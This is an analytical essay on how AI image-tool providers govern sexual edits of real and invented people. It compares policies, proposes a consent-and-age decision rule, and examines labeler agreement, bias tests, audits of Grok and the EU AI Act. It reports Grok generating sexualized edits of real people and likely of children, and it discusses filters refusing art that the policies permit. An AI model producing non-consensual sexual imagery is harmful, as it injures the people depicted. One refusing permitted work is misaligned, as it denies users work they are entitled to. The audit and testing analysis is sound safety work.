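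The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had tiers, which the blogger thezvi summarized in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It prohibited sexual content involving minors outright, even when a user supplied the material and asked the model only to change it. Erotica was "sensitive" content, which the model could produce in suitable contexts and could transform if a user supplied it. This permission is mild for text, since transforming text usually means translating or summarizing it. But when the stranger uploads the lecturer's portrait, he wants the photograph transformed, so some other rule has to protect her.

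| Provider | Sexual terms with a stated meaning | Real adults | Invented adults | People under 18 | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | No "non-consensual intimate content"; no use of a likeness without consent that "could confuse authenticity" | No rule in the usage policies; the 2025 Model Spec allowed erotica in suitable contexts | No sexualizing anyone under 18 | What is intimate; which contexts suit erotica |
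| Anthropic | "Sexually explicit", through four kinds of example | No non-consensual intimate imagery, and no tools for making it | No sex acts, fetishes, sexual fantasies or erotic chats | No sexualizing minors, even in fiction | What is intimate; what relates to a fantasy |
| Google | "Sexually explicit", through the purpose of the content | Nothing that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery | No pornography; possible exceptions for art, science, education and documentary work | Nothing related to child sexual abuse or exploitation | The purpose; whether public benefits outweigh harms |
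| SpaceXSI | None | No nudifying, and no altering a likeness to show an "intimate or sexual context" | No specific rule | No sexualizing children | Which contexts are sexual; whether consent matters |
| Meta | Nudity and sexual activity, in detail | No non-consensual intimate imagery, under a three-part test; no "derogatory sexualized" altered content | Removal, an adults-only limit or a warning label, depending on what the picture shows | A separate standard | What is derogatory; when a poster's intent is clear |

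### What the wording decides

Suppose the lecturer wants to know whether these rules forbid the stranger's bikini edit. Google and Anthropic both prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery, but neither policy states whether a bikini is intimate, and the law gives them no common definition to fall back on. Anthropic also forbids humiliating people, which helps her only if the stranger reveals that aim. The SpaceXSI wording comes closer, since "undressing" a real person plausibly includes replacing her suit with a bikini. The xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*|

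 wording that preceded it prohibited depicting people "in a pornographic manner", which would hardly cover a bikini.

Rules that don't mention sex protect her better. OpenAI's ban on using a likeness without consent covers a realistic picture of her in a bikini just as it covers one of her robbing a bank. Meta removes "unwanted manipulated imagery" of a private adult, sexual or not, if she reports it herself. Google accepts complaints from adults whose likeness another user has generated or altered in the Gemini app without their explicit consent, if they have a personal Google account and live where Google offers selfie verification.

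These routes fit her complaint well, but she can use Meta's and Google's only after she has found the image. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) had a rule that would help sooner. It told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without explicit consent. Read literally, that rule also stops a guest from brightening a wedding photograph without the explicit consent of everyone in it.

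For invented adults, the companies' policies use different criteria. Anthropic's policy lists acts and themes, so a plain nude isn't obviously covered. An earlier version also prohibited pornographic content and content meant for certain uses, but a reviewer can't see the intended use in a picture. Google's policy still relies on purpose, with "sexual gratification" as one of its examples.

Meta's standard is the most detailed, and it has some odd results. Meta removes digital nudes whether or not they look like photographs, but makes allowances for "real-world art". If the art student draws a nude in charcoal and posts a photograph of the paper, adults can see it behind a warning label. If an image model produces the same drawing, Meta removes it. The distinction is easy to state and lets Meta act without deciding what counts as art, but nothing visible in the two pictures explains the different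 treatment.

The companies agree most closely on minors. Anthropic is the most explicit, defining a minor as anyone under 18 in every country and extending its rule to fiction. OpenAI's rule covers anyone under 18, and Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* adds that Gemini should not generate outputs that sexualize children. SpaceXSI refers to "children" without giving an age. None of the four usage policies mentions apparent age, so a reader can't tell what happens when an adult looks younger than 18, or when a user claims that a young-looking person is 25. (The under-18 principles that OpenAI added to its Model Spec in December 2025 concern teenagers as users, not as people in pictures.)

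A published policy also doesn't show what the software will do. Anthropic warns that a block by its real-time safeguards doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the policy, so an outsider can't work out the rule from the refusals.

### X's rule and Meta's appeals

In January 2026 X announced changes meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes. That restriction is closer to a rule than anything in the usage policy that SpaceXSI put into force in August. "Revealing clothes" is a vague term, but it clearly includes a bikini. The August policy's phrase, "intimate or sexual context", is broader because it can cover a fully dressed person in a sexual scene, but it is harder to apply to a woman standing in a lecture hall.

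The narrower wording made failures easier to demonstrate. The bikini edit that Reuters' testers obtained clearly broke X's promise, whether or not the image counts as sexual, and Virginia's lawsuit relies on the same gap between what X promised and what its tool produced. If X had promised only to stop "sexual" edits, it could have replied that a man in swimwear isn't sexual.

Meta's experience illustrates the opposite choice. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) dealt with two AI-made nudes. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. One image was a view from behind of a woman resembling an Indian public figure, with her face visible, and was probably made from a picture of her in beachwear. The other showed a hand grabbing the breast of a woman resembling an American public figure.

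Meta had removed the American image automatically because it had already banked a copy that its staff had judged to break the rules. A user reported the Indian image for pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and also closed the appeal. Meta removed that image only after the Board took the case. Meta said it had relied on media reports when it banked the American image, and there had been none about the Indian one.

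The nude from behind broke Meta's rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which Meta said covers manipulated images sexualized in ways "likely to be unwanted by the target". It did not break the nudity standard, which prohibits close-ups of bare buttocks, because it was not a close-up. The Board held that both images had to be removed and recommended clearer words: "non-consensual" in place of "derogatory", and a broader term than "photoshop". It also wanted Meta to treat signs of AI generation as evidence that the person had not consented. The user who posted the American image said he wanted to entertain people, not harass anyone, but moderators applying a rule based on consent don't have to decide whether that was true.

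The same phrase also led Meta to remove too much. A user had posted a film poster altered to put the faces of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz on two comic figures pinching each other's chests through their clothes. Meta removed it as derogatory sexualized photoshop, then admitted its mistake when the case reached the Oversight Board (2024). A moderator with only that phrase as guidance could defend removing the poster or leaving it up, since it is altered and unwanted by its targets but only faintly sexual.

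Meta has since changed "photoshop" to "digitally created/altered content" but kept "derogatory". The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, shows why the remaining vagueness matters for people who aren't famous. An Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers reported it as a fake made without her consent. Meta's specialists decided the video broke no rule and limited it to adults.

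Their reasoning depended on the meaning of "near nude", a term that appears in three of Meta's policies. In all three it covers someone whose listed body parts are partly visible behind an object, a digital overlay or see-through clothing. Only the policy on non-consensual intimate imagery extends it to lingerie in a private setting, so the woman counted as near nude under that policy but not the other two. That policy also required a sign that she hadn't consented. Meta told the Board that a report from her would have been enough, but she had already closed her account.

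The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and held that AI-made sexualized impersonation is non-consensual by default. Neither the Board nor the friend had to argue about how much underwear was visible. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* similarly criticizes Meta for judging as nudity what had been reported as impersonation.

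### Rules or standards

The companies have moved in different directions. OpenAI replaced a flat rule on NSFW content with a standard about suitable contexts. Anthropic's policy shifted from the purpose of content to a list of acts. X announced a rule about clothes, and SpaceXSI later published a standard about context. A rule is predictable but misses cases its author didn't foresee, such as a sexual caption on a photograph of a clothed woman. A standard can cover the caption, but two reviewers may interpret it differently, and the same model may apply it differently from one day to the next.

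Anthropic argues for relying mainly on judgment. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) introduced a document used to train the company's general-access Claude models. The document mostly explains why Anthropic wants certain behavior, and keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes matters, including a ban on generating CSAM. Anthropic concedes that rules are more transparent, make violations easier to identify and are harder to talk a model out of, but objects mainly that they can't anticipate every situation. It also worries that a model trained to follow an instruction even where it helps nobody may learn to put protecting itself above the person it is talking to.

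That worry is plausible for a model that gives advice in open-ended conversation, but much less so for a tool that changes clothes in photographs, where the requests are narrow and similar. Anthropic itself would use firm rules where mistakes are severe, where judgment may be unreliable, or where a lack of commitment invites manipulation. Sexual edits of real people meet all three conditions. The woman shown can't undo the picture, the model can't verify what the user tells it, and a user who fails with one story about consent can try another.

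Rules also work better at high volume. A company writes a rule once, but a standard requires a fresh judgment for every request, which takes reviewers' time or produces inconsistent answers. That is reasonable for a court with forty cases a year but burdensome for a service with millions of requests. Rules also treat users alike, however well they word their requests.

Some providers have gone further and chosen a rule because the fact it depends on is easy to check. According to the Android Developers Blog (2026), Google enforces its app store policy against apps that advertise "nudifying" features even if the apps don't have them, so an inspector needs only the advertisement. The rule is crude because it punishes a false claim like a real product, but a developer can easily avoid violating it by not making the claim.

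Applying rules still takes judgment, because somebody has to decide whether a person looks clearly adult or whether a picture centers on the hips. A written procedure can limit that judgment to narrow questions about the picture and settle in advance what follows from the answers.

### An illustrative decision rule

The rule below is for a general-purpose image tool. It begins with two gates, and later answers cannot reverse a refusal at either one.

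*Age gate.* A person counts as possibly under 18 if the provider knows they are under 18, if the request gives an age under 18, or if they don't look clearly adult. The provider refuses any request or result that sexualizes such a person, clothed or not, real or invented. Reviewers who are unsure whether this rule applies treat it as applying, and when it applies they don't fill in the fields below.

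*Consent gate.* This applies to any recognizable real person. Compare the result with the picture that the user first uploaded or, if there is no upload, with everyday dress. Unless the service has verified the person's consent to this edit, refuse if:

- the result has a higher value for exposure, or for pose and focus, than the original;
- the result has the highest value for either, even if the original did too;
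- the edit removes a head covering, or adds sexual fluids, sexual objects or a sexual caption.

A user's claim that the person consents is not enough for a request to pass the consent gate. If the user says the person objects, the request fails, even if the edit is mild. For requests that pass both gates, the reviewer or classifier records five fields separately.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
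| Exposure | 0: everyday clothes. 1: covered about as much as by underwear or swimwear. 2: genitals, pubic area, anus, most of the buttocks or a woman's nipples visible, including through cloth, or hidden only by a bar no bigger than underwear |
| Pose and focus | 0: neither is sexual. 1: the frame centers on the breasts, buttocks or groin, or the pose imitates a sexual act. 2: a sexual act, or a hand on one of those parts |
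| Setting | Private session, verified professional account (a shop, clinic or school, for example), or a tool that posts its pictures in public |
| Change from the original | None, less sexual, more sexual, or no original |
| Stated purpose | Harm to a real person, or anything else |

The fields come from the legal notions in the earlier sections, with garments replaced by coverage. Exposure and pose give the starting answer.

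| | Pose and focus 0 | Pose and focus 1 | Pose and focus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure 0 | Allow | Allow for verified adults | Refuse |
| Exposure 1 | Allow | Allow for verified adults | Refuse |
| Exposure 2 | Allow for verified adults | Refuse | Refuse |

"Verified adults" refers to the user, not the person shown. The remaining fields can change the answer. "Allow for verified adults" becomes "allow" for a verified professional account and "refuse" for a tool that posts in public. A stated purpose of harming a real person turns any answer into "refuse". The "change from the original" field has no further effect because the consent gate has already used it, but recording it lets an outsider check the gate.

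Exposure, pose, setting and purpose can combine in 54 ways (3 × 3 × 3 × 2) once a request has passed the gates, and each combination has one answer. A company that wanted to sell explicit material to adults could change the bottom row and the right-hand column without changing the gates.

### Five edits

Everyone shown in these edits is clearly an adult, and none of the users states a harmful purpose.

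| Edit | What the reviewer records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger replaces the lecturer's suit with a string bikini | Real person, no verified consent, exposure up from 0 to 1 | Refuse at the consent gate |
| A swimwear shop changes the color of a bikini on a catalog model of about 40 | Exposure 1 before and after, pose and focus 0 | Allow |
| An art student deepens the shading in a scanned charcoal nude with no recognizable face | Exposure 2, pose and focus 0, private session | Allow for verified adults |
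| A health charity's verified account changes a leaflet picture of an invented woman of 50, so that she is bare-chested and examining one breast for lumps | Exposure 2, pose and focus 2 | Refuse |
| A user changes the pajamas of an invented woman of 45 to opaque satin lingerie; she sits upright on a bed, looking into the lens | Exposure 1, pose and focus 0, private session | Allow |

The shop gets its picture without proving that its model consented, because the edit doesn't make her picture more sexual. The last two answers look wrong.

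The charity's picture is standard health education, and the rule refuses it for a reason that doesn't apply in a clinic. The professional account doesn't help, because it can relax only the middle answer. The provider should fix the rule by adding one sentence: "For a verified health account, do not count an examination or treatment as a sexual pose or focus." The reviewer then records a 0, the table gives "allow for verified adults", and the account turns that into "allow". Meta similarly labels pictures of self-examination instead of removing them. The new sentence depends on two facts that a checker can confirm, the type of account and the procedure shown. If somebody abuses this exception, the result is a nude of a person who doesn't exist.

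The rule's mistake on the lingerie picture, which the ordered questions about pose also made, is harder to fix. If the rule counted underwear as sexual whenever the picture includes a bed, it would also catch a mattress advertisement and reopen the dispute about whether a garment is underwear or a bikini. If it counted the look into the lens, it would reopen the question of what is coy. Either change would alter the answers to many innocent requests in order to correct the answer for a picture that harms no identifiable person and is no more revealing than a lingerie poster.

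Accepting the error seems better. The provider can limit teenagers' accounts to exposure 0, which addresses the most likely objection. It can also include the lingerie picture in its published worked examples so that reviewers don't "correct" the error case by case.

This is only a judgment about which error is worse, and another provider might reasonably decide otherwise. One that sells mainly to schools, for example, would probably rather refuse the mattress advertisement.

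### Who pays for refusals

The gates will also refuse people who have done nothing wrong, and those costs fall unevenly.

Artists often can't find out what rule they have broken. On OpenAI's community forum, the thread *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No* asks the company to stop "sterilizing" art and complains that the model refuses work the policy permits. One user reported that ChatGPT had said it would never allow explicit content, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced in October 2025 that adult users would be allowed erotica. A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence of what they are, but the user had no better source. Artists who can't predict whether a request will be refused have to plan as if it will be. The provider could name the gate or field behind each refusal with little effort.

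The rule mostly delays retailers. A large swimwear brand can submit its models' releases and verify its account in an afternoon. A woman who sews lingerie at home and photographs a friend wearing it has no release form and perhaps no registered company. Without them, she can recolor the bra in the photo but can't replace it with a new design that covers less of her friend. The provider should accept simple evidence of consent, such as a live check by the friend, so that the rule doesn't favor companies with legal departments.

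If a clinic's health educators can't get a picture of a mastectomy scar or a breast examination, patients who never used the tool can end up with a vaguer leaflet. Google reserves the right to make educational and scientific exceptions, and it added that language partly for academic and journalistic work. But users can't tell beforehand whether an exception applies. A written exception for verified accounts is narrower, but a nurse can rely on it.

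Performers can be refused edits of their own photographs and still lack protection when other people alter them. For example, a 42-year-old burlesque dancer might upload her own stage photograph and ask for a poster with the feather fan held lower. Without a consent check, the gate refuses, even though she ordinarily advertises with such pictures. Meta's three-part test protects people only if the imagery is non-commercial and comes from a private setting, so a stranger's altered version of her professional photographs may fall outside it. The Oversight Board recommended in 2024 that Meta drop that condition for AI-made images. A provider that makes it hard for performers to edit their own photographs should at least protect them from edits by other people.

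The Board accepted that presuming non-consent would sometimes remove pictures people had made willingly, but thought the harm of non-consensual pictures severe enough to justify it. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a sexual edit of a real adult and tick a box to confirm consent, and 950 of them are telling the truth. Refusing everyone denies 950 honest users a picture, while trusting the box produces 50 sexualized pictures of people who never agreed. Refusal is the better policy if one such picture is worse than refusing 19 honest users. It plausibly is, since the refused users can take the picture themselves or use a service that checks consent.

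If only one user in 1,000 were lying, preventing one picture would mean refusing 999 honest users, and the decision would be much closer. Nobody knows the true proportion, and a provider that trusted the box would be unlikely to discover it, because the people in the pictures often never learn that the pictures exist. A live consent check avoids most of this trade-off by letting honest users through. It would probably help artists, shops and performers more than any refinement of the table.

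## Measuring consistency and auditing a policy

The decision rule fixes one answer for every combination of recorded fields, but two reviewers can still fill in those fields differently for the same picture. Consistency requires that different judges, whether people or classifiers, reach the same answer on one case, and that each judge treat like cases alike. A team can do the first without the second, as when two reviewers agree that a woman in running shorts looks suggestive and a man in the same shorts doesn't.

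### Agreement between labelers

Suppose two labelers separately judge the same 1,000 requested edits, all to pictures of adults.

| | Second labeler allows | Second labeler refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler allows | 820 | 50 | 870 |
| First labeler refuses | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 edits, so their *raw agreement* is 90%. Some of that is luck. Each labeler allows 87% of the edits. If both had answered at random in that proportion, both would have allowed 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the edits and both would have refused 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7%, which makes 77.4% agreement. *Kappa* takes the agreement beyond luck and divides it by the most that was possible:

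κ = (0.900 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 90% agreement rate looks much better than the kappa of 0.56 because most of the requests were easy to allow. Of the 180 edits that at least one labeler refused, both refused only 80.

*LAMUS* (2026), a collection of annotated American court opinions, reproduces a commonly used 1977 scale that calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These terms don't reflect what is at stake. In the example, 100 of 1,000 users get an answer that depends on which labeler saw the request.

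Careful labelers seem to reach a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.7 on sexual content. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had generated a picture. The three independently labeled 200 conversations. Their kappa was 0.725 on whether the user had asked for intimate imagery of a real person, and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), labelers of social media posts reached 0.71 on adult content but 0.25 on scams, although their raw agreement exceeded 97% on both.

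Agreement was much lower on some side questions in the Grok study. Two labelers reached only 0.441 on whether the person pictured was a private individual, a content creator, a celebrity or something else. A policy that protects private people more than public figures, as parts of Meta's do, will face the same disagreement. The consent gate avoids it by covering every recognizable real person.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the two labelers in the example had agreed on 450 allowances and 450 refusals and disagreed on the other 100, their raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Fontana and colleagues drew half of their 200 conversations from those a model had already flagged, although the model flagged only about one in twenty conversations in the whole collection. Their kappa may therefore not apply to ordinary traffic, and a provider that publishes a kappa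 should also publish the table of labels used to calculate it.

The reasons for disagreement are more useful to a policy writer than the agreement score. The three researchers disagreed when the original picture was missing, when they couldn't tell whether the person was real, and when they couldn't tell whether the two pictures showed the same person. Better records would settle many of those cases. They also disagreed about whether a picture was intimate and whether an edit had made it more so, which calls for a tighter definition or more worked examples.

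The labelers' backgrounds also matter. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected harmfulness scores from 0 to 4 for generated images and reports them separately by the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. A provider could do the same with ratings of its refusals, since a small team with similar backgrounds may reach a high kappa on judgments that most of the provider's users would dispute.

### Paired tests

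A *paired test* checks whether one judge treats similar cases the same way. The tester submits pairs of pictures that differ in a single feature, such as the person's sex, body size or skin tone, and counts how often the two answers differ.

For example, suppose a provider generates 1,000 pairs of pictures of invented adults aged about 40. The two pictures in each pair have the same pose, framing, background, T-shirt and shorts, but one shows a man and the other a woman. The decision rule allows all 2,000 pictures. If the tool allows both pictures in 925 pairs, refuses both in 15, refuses only the woman in 45 and refuses only the man in 15, it has wrongly refused 6% of the pictures of women and 3% of the pictures of men.

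The evidence of bias comes from the 60 split pairs. If sex made no difference, they would divide about 30 to 30, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Image tools also respond differently to identical requests, so the tester should submit some pictures twice. This random variation splits pairs about evenly, so it can't explain more refusals for women, but it is also an inconsistency.

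Tests of body size and skin tone work the same way. For body size, both people wear the same cut of swimsuit in a size that fits. For skin tone, the tester changes the skin tone but keeps the lighting and clothes the same. Editing software may change other features too, such as narrowing the waist while lightening the skin, so a person has to check each pair before using it.

A filter that refused everything would pass all these tests, so the tester also needs pairs in which the answer should change. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and Krishna, 2025) presents a set of more than 3,020 such images across nine categories of unsafe content, made by using image-editing models to change only the feature that matters to the policy. The set exposed weaknesses in the ability of vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, to distinguish subtly different images. A pair for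 testing the decision rule might show the same invented adult in a business suit, with one image centered on the face and the other on the groin.

Some differences in how a filter treats men and women come from its written policy rather than its classifier. The "Sexy" label in the image filter *SafeVision* (2025) has an entry for women who hide their breasts or genitals with their hands but no equivalent for men, although other entries explicitly cover both sexes. A classifier that follows this label perfectly could give different answers for a man and a woman with bare chests and crossed arms. The decision rule also treats the sexes differently, since it counts a woman's nipples but not a man's. A tester should first check whether the policy itself treats the two pictures differently, and attribute the difference to the classifier only if it doesn't.

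Measurements that look neutral can fail a paired test too. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) defines a skin exposure ratio, which is the area of bare body skin divided by the combined area of body skin, face, clothes and hair. The numerator excludes the face so that ordinary portraits don't score high. If a picture of a woman in a one-piece swimsuit consists of 40 parts body skin, 5 parts face, 45 parts clothes and 10 parts hair, her ratio is 0.40. If she cuts her hair so that it fills only 2 parts, the ratio rises to 0.43. A policy with a cut-off at 0.42 would allow the picture from before the haircut and refuse the one from after it.

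### Women's pictures and men's

The best-known evidence that classifiers rate women's pictures as more sexual than men's predates 2025 and concerns older software. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites Mauro and Schellmann's 2023 work as finding that detectors tend to flag more images of women as sexually suggestive. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) ran three classifiers on artistic nudes and found bias by gender and artistic style. The classifiers also struggled to separate art from pornography from the images alone, even after further training.

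Evidence on newer systems is more limited. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that Balestri's audits from 2024 and 2025 found that ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash moderated sexual and female-specific content more strictly than violent or male-specific content. Later models have since overtaken both.

Unpaired counts can't show whether ratings are biased. In a sample studied by *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), 85% of the AI-made images of women were rated above the mildest level, against 74% of the images of men. Biased ratings would produce such a gap, but so would users asking for more sexual pictures of women, which seems very likely to explain a large part of it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* has the same difficulty because it applied a 2018 detector to generated pictures of men and women, and it concedes that the detector may be biased. A higher rate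 for women could therefore come from the generator or the detector.

Nobody seems to have published a paired test of the filters inside the leading image tools of late 2026, but it is reasonable to suspect those filters of bias. For instance, the detector used in *Bias at the End of the Score* was trained on 100,000 machine-labeled images, and a classifier trained that way can reproduce the labeling model's mistakes.

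A provider could run the test on its own filter with a few thousand generated pictures. Article 4a of the AI Act, which the European Union added in July 2026, also lets providers process real people's sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain biases, but it doesn't require them to look for those biases. They may use such data only if synthetic or anonymized data can't serve the purpose, which favors testing with invented pairs. They must also keep the sensitive data from other parties, so an outside auditor would have trouble repeating a test that relied on it, while a set of invented adults can be shared with anyone.

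### Counting Grok's pictures

Outside researchers have counted Grok's sexualized pictures several times, with very different results. The earliest large audit was by AI Forensics and is described in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label 20,000 images dated 25 December to 1 January, which about 8,500 users had requested. The model labeled 53% of them as showing people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those images showed women.

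Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and confirmed the proportions, but a check of that size can confirm a share near 53% only to within about ten points. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the audit is exhaustive or that its findings hold beyond the data collected. Because the model classified finished pictures, the count includes both edits requested by strangers and edits requested by people who wanted a bikini picture of themselves.

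The Center for Countering Digital Hate applied a broader label to a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It counted a picture as sexual if it showed somebody in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The Center labeled 12,995 of the images (65%) as sexualized and scaled this up to the 4.6 million images that Grok had made, for an estimate of 3,002,712 (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

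The estimate is reported to seven digits, which is more precision than the method allows. Sampling error is small, about 30,000 images either way. But according to Red Hot Cyber, the Center labeled the images with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of true cases that get flagged. With about 13,000 flagged images, that score implies some 1,300 mistakes. If most of them were in the same direction, the estimate would move by up to about 300,000 images.

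The choice of label matters much more than either error. Conger and colleagues analyzed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January for The New York Times. One model picked out pictures of women, a second judged whether they were sexual, and people reviewed a selection. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, were sexual pictures of women. That is more than a million below the Center's figure for nearly the same days, partly because the newspaper counted only women. If the 81% share of women that AI Forensics found also held for the Center's images, about 53% of the Center's sample would have been sexualized pictures of women. That is still well above 41%, so the rest of the gap must come from where each team drew the line on "sexual", or from the days and images it covered.

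Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh, in a 24-hour analysis, found about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour.

Fontana and colleagues used the narrowest label, counting a conversation only if the user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok produced it.

| Who counted | Period | What counted | Result |
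|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, revealing clothes or sexual-looking fluid | 65%, about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January (sample) | Sexualized pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bloomberg | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying pictures | 6,700 an hour |
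| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | A request for intimate imagery of a real person, which Grok fulfilled | 2.94% to 3.05% of conversations with a generated image |

The figure fell by 95% between the second row and the last, from 65% to 3%, but nobody can say how much of the fall came from X's restrictions and how much from the change of label. Some of it is real, because X had restricted the feature in January and AI Forensics, which used its own label throughout, saw the share in minimal attire drop below 10%. An auditor who went on counting bikinis would have missed most of the confirmed cases in the later sample, because only 5.2% involved a change into swimwear, while 20.2% involved a new pose or camera angle.

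The 3% figure depends on choices made in the analysis. An open-source model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations (5.3%). One researcher then reviewed all the flagged cases, working alone so that fewer people had to see disturbing material, and confirmed 1,526. Excluding 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%. Another 1,436 conversations were excluded because their images were no longer available. The worst images may be overrepresented among these, since users or X may have deleted them.

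The team thinks the model probably missed few cases, because it caught more than 98% of the true ones in 200 test conversations. That works out to about one missed case among the 100 test conversations the model hadn't flagged. At that rate, the roughly 47,400 unflagged conversations in the whole collection would contain about 470 more cases, nearly a third as many as the team confirmed. One missed case is too little evidence to estimate that number reliably, which is a reason for auditors to review far more of the conversations a filter doesn't flag.

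Counts of public pictures also combine what a tool will generate with what people ask it for. After X limited image generation to paying users, verified accounts went from 22% of generations to practically all of them, according to AI Forensics. Such a change can sharply reduce the number of sexualized pictures even if the model responds to each request exactly as before. In the February and March sample, nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so closing a few accounts could also change the rate without any change to the software.

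A behavioral audit avoids this problem, because the auditor makes the requests and records the answers. Ofcom announced such an audit of X and Grok on 17 February (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023), which it keeps updating, describes the work as research by its own staff in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices that Ofcom manages, as part of its investigation into X. Ofcom hasn't announced the sample, labels or results, including in its October update on the case. A test like this can establish how Grok responds to particular requests, but not how often users make them.

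Ofcom can also demand internal records, which outside researchers can't. Fontana and colleagues had to collect conversations through ten accounts made for the purpose. Marsh, of the research organization AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the organization's research into non-consensual sexual images on the platform.

### The yardstick in the AI Act

Providers in the EU now have a legal test to meet. Article 5(1a) of the AI Act, part of the ban that began to apply on 2 December, sets out two ways in which a company can break the law by putting a system on the market. The first is that producing non-consensual intimate material or CSAM is the system's intended purpose, as with an app sold for undressing people. The second covers general tools, and has two conditions:

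- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

An outside audit can contribute a lot to the first condition. If testers using ordinary requests get prohibited pictures again and again, the outcome is plainly reproducible, and a published audit makes it hard for the provider to call it unforeseeable. AI Forensics reported that Grok's users had needed only simple prompts. (Those events came before the ban, and most bikini pictures probably fall outside it anyway.)

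The second condition is harder to audit. Recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. Under the recital, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking into account known and foreseeable misuse.

Tech Policy Press called the ban's enforcement unclear while lawmakers were still working on it, and the final wording remains open to criticism. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the output, while under the recital it is enough to reduce it sufficiently. Neither gives a rate, a number of trials or a set of test requests. Two auditors could get the same result, say four prohibited pictures in 10,000 attempts, and disagree about whether the provider had broken the law.

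Leaving out a fixed rate has some merit, because it would soon be out of date and companies would have little reason to do better than it required. The reference to the state of the art raises the standard as competitors improve. But "demonstrably" has to mean that the provider can show someone its evidence, which consists of tests with a stated size and result. The Commission could ask for such tests in its guidelines, which are still open for consultation, without setting a pass mark.

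### What a clean test proves

Suppose a provider tests its tool with 3,000 requests that its policy prohibits, all concerning adults, and the tool refuses every one. The tool may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is at least 5% for any *p* up to about 3/*n*, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day.

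That figure is an upper limit, and it assumes that all million edits resemble the test requests. If only one in twenty does, the limit falls to 50 a day. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out more than one failure per million such requests would take 3 million. If a test finds three failures in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.26%.

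The calculation also needs independent trials. If a tester writes 100 requests about each of 30 photographs, results for the same photograph will tend to be correlated, and the 3,000 trials may be worth only a few hundred independent ones. A person or classifier has to recognize the failures, and one that misses one in ten makes the tool look safer than it is. The result applies only to the version tested, so a new model, a changed system prompt or a different filter threshold requires a new run.

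The provider should also report how often the tool refuses requests that the policy allows. It could run 3,000 such requests, such as recoloring a catalog bikini or adjusting the background of a charcoal nude, and publish the number refused. A provider under pressure from Article 5(1a) can pass a test for prohibited outputs by refusing all swimwear, and only the refusal count would reveal this.

### Tests that need legal cover

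Consent solves most of the legal problem of testing with images of adults. Testers can use photographs of colleagues who have explicitly agreed to the particular edits, or pictures of invented people. No one can consent on behalf of a child, and anyone who tests whether a tool will produce CSAM commits a serious crime if it does. Auditors can also run into such material without looking for it. In its random sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualized images that probably showed children.

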